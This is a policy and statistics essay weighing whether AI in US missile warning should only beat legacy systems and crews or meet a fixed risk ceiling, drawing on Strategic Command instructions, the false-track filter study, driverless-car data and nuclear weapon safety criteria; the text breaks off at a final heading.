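# Judging AI missile warning against legacy systems and human analysts

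## How missile warning works and how its errors are counted

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, judging whether it is a threat, and reporting it to commanders and political leaders while they still have time to act. The United States uses infrared satellites to detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, large ground radars to pick up the missile later in its flight, and software and watch crews to turn the signals into reports. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes much less. The system can fail by missing a real launch, which leaves forces and cities without warning, or by reporting a launch that never happened, which could at worst lead a president to start a nuclear war by mistake.

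Machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples instead of from a programmer, is now entering this system, and people disagree about what test it should pass. Some ask only that it make fewer errors than the algorithms and crews it replaces. Some want a fixed limit on risk, regardless of how earlier systems performed. Others think error rates cannot settle the question. Part of this disagreement is substantive, and part arises because people use "error" for anything from a flicker on a screen to a nuclear war.

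### From the satellite to the president

SI 534-16, a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, sets out the missile warning procedure. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET means nuclear detonation), Hayes (2026) examines the redacted text, which his Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes grants that later orders may have superseded the instruction and that much of the equipment may have changed, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

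Missile warning starts with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), about 22,000 miles up. Six were in orbit in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). They send their data through relay stations to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Software there combines the data into event reports, and the crew of operators and analysts on shift decides whether to release them. Radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England watch for the same missiles as they climb into view. A centre at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, correlates the sensor reports and advises NORAD's commander, who judges whether North America is under attack. That judgement goes to the US president, the US secretary of defense and the Canadian government.

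SI 534-16 divides the work into three steps. Detection means distinguishing a launch from known satellites and from background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means using the event's location, heading and other features to work out whether it threatens anyone of concern to the United States. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer or by voice. Mistakes can occur at each step. Software may misclassify glare as a rocket plume, an analyst may mistake a test shot for an attack, and an operator may send a message by accident. To guard against such accidents, units that warn of regional attacks must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

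For all three steps, the instruction ties the ability to do the job to the rate of anomalous reports. Commanders can adjust that relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". So Strategic Command never had an error-free system as its benchmark, although the rest of the instruction implies otherwise by repeatedly calling for "unambiguous" information. Hayes calls that expectation "misleading if not delusional".

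The main protection against a single sensor's mistake is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Sunlight on high cloud can fool an infrared telescope, but it returns no radar echo. A radar can mistake another object for a warhead, but an infrared sensor would have had no rocket plume to detect a few minutes earlier. The chance that both are wrong at once is the product of two small probabilities, but only if the two kinds of sensor fail independently. Two infrared satellites that watch one plume from different angles, which the instruction calls stereo coverage, locate the missile much more accurately than one can, but the same reflected sunlight might fool both. Radar also detects the missile later, so a leader who waits for it loses part of the roughly half hour available.

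### What counts as a false report

SI 534-16 defines errors for the units that report regional launches. A false report is a released missile report that did not meet the release criteria "or that did not occur". A missed event, which the instruction calls a mission failure, is a missile event that met the release criteria but the operator did not release. The instruction has separate entries for reporting one missile twice and reporting the wrong type of missile.

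These definitions determine what a baseline (the measured performance of the existing system) would contain. USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), an earlier directive for the same units, defined a false report as one that failed the criteria and described an event that had not happened. Under the 2011 text, either condition was enough. Suppose a glint of sunlight satisfies every release criterion and the crew sends out a warning. This is a false report under the 2011 wording, but it would be valid under the 2004 directive, which defined a valid event as any reported event that met the criteria. Now suppose a crew reports a real launch a few seconds before the data meet the criteria. That is also a false report under the 2011 wording but not under the 2004 wording. Evaluators may well have used common sense in such cases, but a comparison of false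 reports from before and after the change could still show a jump when performance had stayed the same.

The definition of a missed event excludes launches too faint to meet the release criteria. A new detector that picks up fainter missiles might therefore show no gain on this measure. Strategic Command also grades regional warning on ten measures of effectiveness, but these are redacted in the released text.

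### The threshold, and why regional warning tolerates more mistakes

Any detector, whether a person, a hand-written algorithm or a neural network, in effect gives each signal a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer missiles but raises more false alarms.

Some invented numbers show how sharply false alarms can rise as misses fall. Suppose background signals score 0 on average and missiles score 5, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 3, the detector misses 2.3 percent of missiles and raises a false alarm on 0.13 percent of background signals, or 1,350 per million. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts misses to 0.13 percent but raises false alarms to about 22,750 per million. The detector itself is no better or worse, because only the threshold has changed. A better detector increases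 the gap between the two averages. If missiles scored 6 instead of 5, a threshold of 3 would give a rate of 0.13 percent for both misses and false alarms. A buyer therefore can't evaluate a claim of "fewer false alarms" unless the seller also gives the miss rate at the same threshold.

The United States balances speed against certainty differently for different missiles. Short-range missiles arrive within minutes, and the troops under them mainly need to take cover. Regional commanders have therefore adopted what SI 534-16 calls "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts "the increased likelihood of false event reports". A false report interrupts the troops' night and weakens some of their trust in the siren. Strategic warning, which might lead to a presidential decision about nuclear weapons, has "little room for error", according to the instruction. Both kinds use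 the same satellites and control station, but an error rate that crews measure in regional warning reflects the priority given to speed there and does not carry over to strategic warning without further argument.

### Four levels of error

Claims about AI in missile warning often slide between events that lie far apart in the chain:

- A false track is a moving object or flicker that software wrongly treats as a possible missile, before any person has reported it. Engineers can count these by the hour.
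- A false report is a warning message that has gone out to users about an event that did not happen or did not meet the release rules.
- A false alarm at senior level is one that brings commanders together to decide whether an attack is under way. Hayes reproduces a table from a 1985 study by Barbara Marsh at the Naval Postgraduate School, covering the late 1970s and early 1980s. Conferences to evaluate possible threats grew fourfold over that time, yet only six events led on to a threat assessment conference.
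- A mistaken launch is the firing of nuclear weapons in answer to an attack that never took place. No country has ever done this.

At each level, people and procedures filter out most of what reaches them, and nobody outside the system knows in what proportion. A study in which machine learning removes false tracks measures only false tracks, not false reports. If crews were already discarding nearly all of those tracks, the number of false reports might hardly change. Some false reports also don't begin as tracks. SI 534-16 covers faults in the reporting system itself, and requires a unit to shut down its own message links if nothing else will stop the false data. Reducing false tracks may still be worthwhile because it frees the crew's attention, but it can't be treated as evidence of a lower risk of mistaken launch.

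### Two standards from the railways

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes the two main ways of judging a new system. GAMAB, from the French for "at least as good overall", is a relative standard that requires a new system to carry no more total risk than the equivalent system already in service. MEM, for minimum endogenous mortality, is an absolute standard that sets the same limit whatever system is being replaced. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group from technical causes such as traffic, machines and work, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year, for children between 5 and 15. A single new system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

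A system can pass either test and fail the other. Software that halves the risk of a very dangerous predecessor satisfies GAMAB but may still exceed the MEM ceiling. If the predecessor was excellent, somewhat worse software fails GAMAB even though its risk may be well below that ceiling.

GAMAB and MEM both need adapting before they fit missile warning. GAMAB compares overall safety, so a new train can be worse on one hazard if it makes up for this on another, with both measured in deaths. Missile warning has two kinds of error, missed events and false reports, so a relative standard must either set how many false reports equal one missed event or require that neither gets worse. It also needs a baseline, and the operational tests of the infrared satellites are the natural source. MEM needs no baseline, but its ceiling is in deaths per person per year, so someone must estimate how often a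 false report would lead to war, which is much harder than counting false reports.

### What a clean record proves

Both standards are also hard to test when errors are rare, because showing that an error rate is low takes many trials. If a system's true error rate is p per trial, the chance that it completes n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that fits such a record at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so that value is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred trials without an error show that the error rate is probably below 1 percent, but showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

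The rule can put a low limit on the miss rate for ordinary launches, because real missiles fly every day. Hayes cites between six and twenty in an uneventful shift at Buckley. A crew that handled ten a day for a year without a miss would have 3,650 trials and could put its miss rate below about 1 in 1,200. Even this limit is optimistic, since missiles of the same type fired from the same site on the same night are hardly independent trials, and a routine test launch differs from a surprise attack.

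The rule tells us almost nothing useful about the risk of a mistaken launch. The United States put its first Defense Support Program infrared warning satellite into orbit in 1970 and has had no mistaken launch in the 56 years since. If each year counts as one trial, the upper bound is about 5 percent a year, or one mistaken nuclear war every couple of decades. Few people believe the true risk is that high, but they have to base that belief on what they know about the safeguards, because the record alone can't rule it out. The same problem applies to both the legacy system (the sensors, hand-written algorithms and procedures in use before any machine learning) and its successor.

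### What is being replaced

The Defense Support Program grew to 23 satellites, the last launched in 2007. The Space Force retired the final two in September 2026, according to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. SBIRS will stay in service until a new generation of satellites replaces it. Lockheed Martin finished the first of the new high-orbit satellites in January 2026, and *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from Congress's auditor, GAO, put its launch no earlier than October. The Pentagon also plans to add at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, according to GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver*.

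Machine learning is used on the ground, in the software that processes satellite data. FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) is the Space Force's new system for handling data from both old and new satellites. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operational use. SciTec (2025), the company that wrote the software, said that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this is "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system". A SciTec executive had used nearly the same words in a sponsored interview, Breaking Defense's *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning*. Space Operations Command, which runs the squadron, and Space Systems Command, which bought the software, also announced the acceptance. Both praised the software's accuracy and speed, but neither mentioned AI.

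The evidence that American missile warning uses machine learning is thus a phrase from the vendor. The claim is probably true, since the government owns the code and could check. But "AI/ML" could mean a neural network that decides which flickers are missiles or a fitted filter that cleans up the image beforehand, and SciTec does not say which. It also gives no error rate. Higher sensitivity can come from a better detector or from a lower threshold, and an outsider cannot tell which without the false-alarm rate. The distinction will matter more because the newer satellites produce "more detections, more tracks, more false alarms", as the executive told Breaking Defense.

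The 11th Squadron's part of the work covers regional events, where the doctrine tolerates false reports. In the interview, SciTec expected its software to reach strategic operations in 2026. *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article Sodders wrote for the Space Force's buying command in about April 2025, gives early 2027 as the date by which FORGE would support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock mission it calls "no-fail". The officers Sodders interviewed also want FORGE to take in ground radar data and match it with the satellite data. That could improve tracks, but it would also run both halves of dual phenomenology through the same software. A single fault could then disable two safeguards that had been counted as separate, which is called a common-mode failure.

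The Space Force also intends to upgrade FORGE at least once a year, its programme executive said in DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment* (2025). If an upgrade changes how the software detects missiles, the trial count n in the rule of three goes back to zero, unless someone can show that the old trials still apply to the new version.

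## The case for asking AI only to beat what it replaces

Missile warning systems make mistakes whether or not they contain machine learning. If a commander rejects a new detector because it is imperfect, the old algorithms and crews will keep making their own errors. If the new detector would have made fewer, the commander has kept the larger risk. This basic argument for a relative standard assumes that an error does the same harm whoever makes it, so a missile missed by a tired analyst is no more acceptable than one missed by an AI. A relative standard also lets people choose between two systems without agreeing on how much risk of nuclear war is tolerable, which is probably much of its appeal.

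In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London institute Chatham House, uses the episode to show what a false alarm from AI might lead to. But the Soviet software used no machine learning, so the episode is also evidence about the kind of system that AI would replace. (It counts in favour of the human part of that system, since Petrov caught the mistake.)

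Several analysts expect AI to improve on this record. Messmer thinks that AI in early warning could lower the risk of war by giving leaders more time to decide, though she also worries about new false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect when a sensor starts producing odd readings. The second idea matters because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, report that some scholars expect more accurate and timely warning to steady a crisis, while others fear that machines will escalate one before people can step in. The optimists describe what AI could do, but none of these three works gives an error rate for a warning system that uses it.

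### Buyers already use this test

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invited bids for AI software that would combine radar, satellite and intelligence data into a current picture of missile and space threats. The main requirement, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), is that bidders should show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over "existing baseline systems" in detecting events, characterising them and working out who is responsible.

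The unit also required results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. For accuracy, Peck reports only the relative requirement, with no figure for what counts as "significant". One likely reason is that delay is easy to measure, but there is no agreed standard for how accurate a warning system must be. The baseline may also be easy to beat on some tasks, since the unit says that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects".

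The software must attach a confidence score to each alert, and the alerts may go to an analyst or straight into an automated process. Whoever receives them must choose a confidence threshold for responding, so a test at one command's threshold would not show whether the product beats the baseline at another's.

Other missile-warning systems have also been compared with their predecessors. When FORGE's new data-processing software went into use in 2025, Space Operations Command said the software would let the system work "with more accuracy at a faster cadence", but gave no figures for either the old software or the new. A 2012 evaluation found a new infrared satellite at least as capable as the old ones.

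### The false-track study

The most detailed public figures on machine learning in American missile warning appear to come from a project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Anita McCorvey, whose group at Space Systems Command maintains the infrared satellites, entered it with her team in an internal competition in 2022. Kane reports in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition* that the idea beat more than 80 others, and likens it to "spam filters for false missile events".

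Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. McCorvey's team proposed algorithms that would draw on logs of past operations to classify each track as real or false as the data came in, using dozens of features such as motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80 percent of the false tracks and discarded no real events.

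McCorvey defends the project as a way to reduce the demands on the crew's attention. If existing technology can cut down what operators must read and evaluate before they make the final decision, she told Sodders, "it is my obligation to do so". *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes the operations floor at Buckley after a first alert, when tracks start to fill the screens and crews have seconds instead of minutes to deal with them.

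Northrop Grumman developed the filter software for the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation. According to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, the company planned to start operational use in 2025. The Space Force had aimed to accept the software by March of that year. Neither appears to have announced that this happened. In November 2026 Agahi was still describing it as software that Northrop was developing in 2024 and that could help operators "if successful". The Space Force may have accepted the filter quietly, or it may have been superseded by FORGE, which is replacing the ground software that the filter was meant to join. FORGE's acceptance doesn't show whether the filter was accepted, because FORGE is a separate programme with a different contractor.

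### What the numbers imply

An 80 percent cut would reduce 1,200 false tracks per real event to 240. If the Space Force's figures are consistent with each other, 6,500 potential events a month include about 5 real ones, and the filter would leave about 1,300. Crews would face a new track about every half hour on average, instead of every seven minutes. That would be a big relief, but only 1 in 241 of the remaining tracks would be real, so more than 99 percent of the crew's work would still be rejecting false ones.

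"No real event discarded" is harder to interpret, because the Space Force has not published how many real events the study contained. If the mix was the same as in operations, the 100,000 tracks included only about 83 real ones. By the rule of three, discarding none of 83 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3.6 percent. The study may also have split its tracks between training and testing, as is normal in machine learning. If a fifth were for testing, only about 17 real tracks would have been used to test the software. But engineers often add extra examples of the rare class, and the result would be much more impressive with thousands of real tracks. The table shows how much the interpretation depends on the number of real tracks. Its last column assumes 65 real events a year, as the Space Force's figures imply.

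| Real tracks tested, none lost | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95 percent confidence) | Real events lost per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 percent | 10 |
| 83 | 3.6 percent | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 0.02 |

These are upper limits, and the true miss rate could be far lower. But they hold only if the trials are independent, and two satellites watching one launch might produce two tracks that pass or fail together.

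Even the figure of 65 real events a year is doubtful. Hayes's count of six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley would mean at least 180 a month, even with one shift a day. At 1,200 false alarms per missile, that would produce more than 200,000 false alarms a month, not 6,500. Perhaps the Space Force counted only launches of special interest as "real", or perhaps the 6,500 had already passed an earlier screen that the 1,200 had not. Whatever the explanation, outsiders shouldn't treat 1,200 to 1 as a well-defined baseline.

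It is also unclear whether the filter hides the tracks it rejects or only labels them. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that crews would never see most of the rejected tracks. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, in an interview with C4ISRNET, described software that marks a track as probably not a missile and still shows it to the operator. If the software hides the track, a wrong rejection becomes a missed event unless another sensor picks up the missile. If it only adds a label, the operator can correct the mistake but saves less time, because they still have to look at the track. A buyer therefore can't assume both the full time savings of hiding tracks and the full protection against misses that comes from showing them.

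### What "better" has to mean

"Fewer errors" isn't a clear enough test when misses and false alarms both count. Only 1 track in 1,201 is real, so a filter that rejected every track would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but miss every missile. The safest reading of the relative standard is that a new system must lower either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate while keeping the other equal or lower. Testers still have to decide how close counts as "equal", which statisticians handle by setting a non-inferiority margin.

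This test is especially hard for the false-track filter, which works on tracks the existing software has already found. The filter can wrongly remove real missiles, but it can't add any that the software missed. It can reduce missed events only by clearing the screen, which may make the crew less likely to overlook a real missile.

I will use invented numbers to illustrate how large that help would have to be. Suppose the crew overlooks 1 percent of real missiles on a crowded screen and 0.5 percent on a clear one. If the filter hides a fraction f of real missiles, the total miss rate becomes f + (1 − f) × 0.5 percent, which is lower than the original 1 percent only if f is below about 0.5 percent. To show that f is this low, the team would need to test the filter on about 600 real tracks and find that it hid none, so 83 would be far too few. The published result is therefore compatible with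 a filter that makes the whole system better or one that makes it worse. I don't think this is much reason for pessimism, because a press release is a poor place to look for a test design, and the Space Force may well have the missing figures.

### The comparison with driverless cars

The fullest public debate about the relative standard has been over driverless cars. In their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled what would happen if regulators made the public wait for nearly perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve with use, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect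 in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario.

This argument depends mainly on the assumptions that human drivers kill a large and known number of people during each year of delay, and that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. But Kalra thought that a backlash against one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right threshold for regulators to set probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

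Driverless cars have since built up a safety record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study of earlier data, summarised in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, responded with an almost pure version of the relative argument. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected the machines to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths.

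This argument is strong for cars, mainly because the baseline data are so good. The institute compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places over the same period. Waymo had 64 crashes and human drivers had 900,509, according to Collision Repair Mag. That is about 1.3 and 4.1 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

Even so, the comparison took a lot of work. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, while driverless car companies had to report even scrapes. The researchers judged that only 22 percent of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Where data were thin, the result was unclear. In Austin, where Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

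Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025 and suffered 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the federal road safety regulator NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet that covered this distance without a death would only just have shown that it was no deadlier than the national average. That average includes motorways and country roads, so it isn't quite the right benchmark for city taxis. Even on the roads, a relative standard that is easy to apply to common accidents is much harder to apply to rare disasters.

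Missile warning offers far less data for this comparison than driving does. Its crews may handle many routine launches, but no one has measured how they perform in a nuclear attack on the United States, because there has never been one. The harm from delaying adoption is also unknown. RAND could start from more than 37,000 road deaths in 2016, but researchers can only estimate the danger of the legacy warning system, since there has been no mistaken launch to count. The argument that AI improves with use also applies only in part. Routine launches can improve a classifier, but as Messmer points out, little data exists from nuclear crises, where an error would matter most.

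### Bad baselines and small concessions

The main objection to the relative standard is that beating a dangerous system doesn't make the new one safe. Streetsblog USA (2026) made this point about the Waymo results when it called the human-driver safety bar "way too low". The verdict can also depend on the baseline. NHTSA's state figures for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a car with a rate of 1.0 would be clearly safer than the average in New Mexico but clearly more dangerous than the average in Rhode Island. In missile warning, a buyer with a poor legacy algorithm could likewise approve software that a buyer with a good one would reject.

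Small concessions can also add up. Suppose testers accept each new version if its miss rate is no more than 5 percent higher, in relative terms, than the previous version's. After ten upgrades that each use the full allowance, the miss rate is 63 percent higher than at the start, even though every version passed. This matters for software like FORGE, which the Space Force intends to upgrade at least once a year.

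A rule that officially allows no decline doesn't fully remove the problem, because small tests can miss small declines. A filter that loses 1 percent of real missiles has a 43 percent chance of passing a test of 83 without losing any. Testers could limit the drift by comparing each version with the same fixed reference system and running them all on a growing library of past launches. But this would only keep the risk from rising above its starting level. If that level was too dangerous, the relative standard would still allow it to continue indefinitely.

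Defenders of the relative standard can reply that keeping the existing systems is also dangerous, because the sensors keep changing. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and many more sensors are on the way. The planned budget for the Pentagon's low-orbit tracking satellites rises from $1.69 billion in fiscal 2026 to $3.56 billion in 2027, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. GAO says the agency buying them plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years, and that each batch will need replacing about five years after launch.

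Nobody has published a forecast of how fast false tracks will grow. As an illustration, if they grew fivefold, a crew with the old software would face about 32,500 potential events a month, or one every 80 seconds. An 80 percent filter would bring the number back to roughly 6,500. The crew's job would then be no easier than it was in 2022, but without the filter it would be much harder. It still seems right that a commander who rejects the new software would not keep the old level of risk, because the old software now has to handle different data.

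This reply supports dealing with false tracks, but it doesn't show that machine learning is the best way to do it. The Space Force could also write better conventional filters, add people to each crew, or raise the detection threshold and accept more misses. A fair relative test would compare the AI with the best of these alternatives on the new sensors' data, not only with the software already in place.

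## The case for a fixed limit on risk

The basic reason for wanting a fixed limit is that even the best available option might be too dangerous. In December 2024, Saltini and Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies proposed a limit for nuclear command systems in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. They want nuclear-armed states to agree on the highest acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, which includes a mistaken launch after a false warning. They offer 1 in 10,000,000 a year as an example.

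Three weeks earlier, the American and Chinese presidents had jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan think such promises do little to reduce the risk. A leader in full control can still act on false data, and an operator under time pressure may accept whatever the software reports. A promise of human control also doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

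### The model of reactor safety

The proposal borrows from American reactor regulation. Regulators at first told reactor builders which safety features to install, without asking how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to put probabilities on accidents, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. A target of this type lets the builder choose how to meet it. The commission gives the example of a rule that would require a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet but would not specify a ripcord or an automatic device.

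Saltini and Pan want the same freedom for nuclear command systems, because countries will probably put AI in different parts of their systems and because fixed rules can't keep up with new kinds of failure. Their limit would apply to the whole system, whether it runs on "floppy disks or frontier AI". Strong safeguards could make up for a mediocre detector, but even an excellent detector could fail if its output fed straight into strike recommendations.

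Saltini's later work on the subject doesn't give a number. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) still calls for thresholds, based on the principle that an AI failure "should never result in catastrophic consequences". This principle makes more sense as a design rule that other safeguards must be able to catch any AI failure than as a literal requirement, because no system can reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero. A later primer, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), covers the subsystems for warning, decision support and targeting. Calculating the risk would require a map of this kind, but neither Saltini nor Pan appears to have published a worked estimate for a real warning system.

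### How to calculate the risk

Saltini and Pan recommend the event tree, a method reactor engineers use to trace how a small fault could grow into an accident. Their example starts with an AI system that "hallucinates" a threat, meaning that it confidently reports one that does not exist. Backup systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may check it against the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data moves up the chain of command and someone draws up strike options based on it.

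They put no probabilities on these branches, so the numbers in the table below are invented. The analyst first estimates how often the starting event happens, here once a year, then lists the safeguards in order and estimates how often each one fails. Multiplying these figures gives the rate at which false threats get past every safeguard.

| Stage | Chance that it fails to stop the false threat | How often a false threat gets past this stage |
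|---|---|---|
| False threat enters the system | | once a year |
| Automatic correction | 1 in 100 | once in 100 years |
| Crew | 1 in 100 | once in 10,000 years |
| Second type of sensor | 1 in 100 | once in 1,000,000 years |
| Leader's restraint | 1 in 10 | once in 10,000,000 years |

With these numbers, the system's risk exactly equals the example ceiling. If more sensitive satellites raised false threats to one a month, the risk would rise to 1.2 in 1,000,000 a year, and designers would have to make one of the safeguards at least twelve times better or remove the source of the extra errors. The leader's restraint matters as much as any piece of equipment. If leaders held back only half the time instead of nine times in ten, the risk would be five times as high.

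Each failure rate has to be conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. The false threats that get past automatic correction are probably the most convincing, so a crew that catches 99 percent of ordinary errors may catch far fewer of these. Multiplying the rates also leaves out common-mode failures. Better software could weaken the crew's check, since *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) finds that experts verify less when they work with highly accurate systems.

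One tree covers only one kind of starting event. Others might include sunlight on clouds, a faulty computer chip, or an intruder who plants false data. The ceiling applies to the combined risk from all of them, so ten kinds of event that each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 would add up to ten times the ceiling. Designers would have to give each kind a share of the ceiling, such as 1 in 100,000,000.

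### The limits on warheads

American nuclear forces already work under numerical risk limits for weapons, but not for warning. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, recounts that one bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the break-up and fall damaged or triggered three of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Two later crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, scattered radioactive material.

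On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the military dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set out new limits in a letter to the commission. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces what engineers now call the Walske criteria. They limit the probability that faulty components will set off a nuclear explosion before the weapon has received the signal that prepares it for arming:

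- In normal storage and operation, the probability must not exceed 1 in 1,000,000,000 over the lifetime of each weapon.
- In abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed 1 in 1,000,000 per accident.

Walske helped by specifying what the probabilities measured. Until then, according to Weaver, agencies had quoted probabilities without making clear whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, whether they covered a year or a lifetime, or whether they assumed that an accident had already happened. A ceiling on accidental launch needs to be equally clear about what it covers. If it applied separately to each of the nine nuclear-armed states, and all of them were exactly at the limit, the world would face a risk of about 1 in 11,000 per century.

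The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) extends numerical limits to launches. The chance that faults will ignite a missile's engine must be below 1 in 10,000,000 over the missile's lifetime. For an inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-based missile, the limit is 1 in 1,000,000,000,000. The first limit may be looser than it sounds, because a force of 400 missiles in service for 40 years could meet it and still have a risk of almost 1 in 1,000,000 a year that one of them would ignite. That is about ten times the ceiling that Saltini and Pan suggest, though it would break their ceiling only if an ignition without an armed warhead counts as a nuclear launch.

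The Air Force manual sets no numerical limit for authorization, the step at which the weapon system receives permission for use. Its table lists that step as "Not applicable". This gap matters for missile warning because a president who ordered a launch after a false warning would be giving a valid order. The missiles would work as designed, and the launch would break none of the manual's limits.

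No public equivalent of the Walske criteria has been found for missile warning. Hayes (2026) shows in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that Strategic Command's 2011 instruction does contain some numerical standards. A type of sensor rates "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, and regional warning units must report any status change lasting more than two minutes. But the released text uses words such as "unambiguous", not numbers, for the accuracy of strategic warning. According to Hayes, Strategic Command also puts a number on the reliability of its command-and-control procedures. The public record thus shows that the military measures how reliably its procedures would work in a nuclear strike. It does not show whether the military limits how often a false warning could lead to one, though a classified limit may exist.

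### Why a clean record is not enough

The strongest reason for a fixed limit is the size of the harm. Regulators can let imperfect driverless cars onto the road because each crash hurts a few people and engineers can learn from it. An accidental nuclear launch could kill millions of people and start a war that killed many more, and no later improvement in the software could make up for that. Many of the victims would be in countries that had no say in the matter. Saltini and Pan expect some states that feel at a military disadvantage to accept more risk from AI in return for faster decisions. A relative standard would let the state with the most dangerous old system take the most risk, while a uniform limit would hold every state to the same level.

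The history of warheads also shows that a clean record proves little. Weaver writes that in the 1950s and 1960s, people could argue that existing practice was working because no bomb had gone off by accident. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, this record shows only that the chance of an explosion was probably below about 9 percent per accident, while Walske's limit was 1 in 1,000,000. The 9 percent figure should be even higher, because in several of the early accidents the bomb had no nuclear core inside.

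When Sandia's new safety group studied how components behaved in fires and crashes, the results shocked even the engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force a switch closed. The group filled a "burned board room" with damaged parts to convince managers and visiting officials. The stockpile had contained these weaknesses all through the years when nothing went wrong. Missile warning could also have undiscovered weaknesses despite its clean record.

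### Is the number arbitrary?

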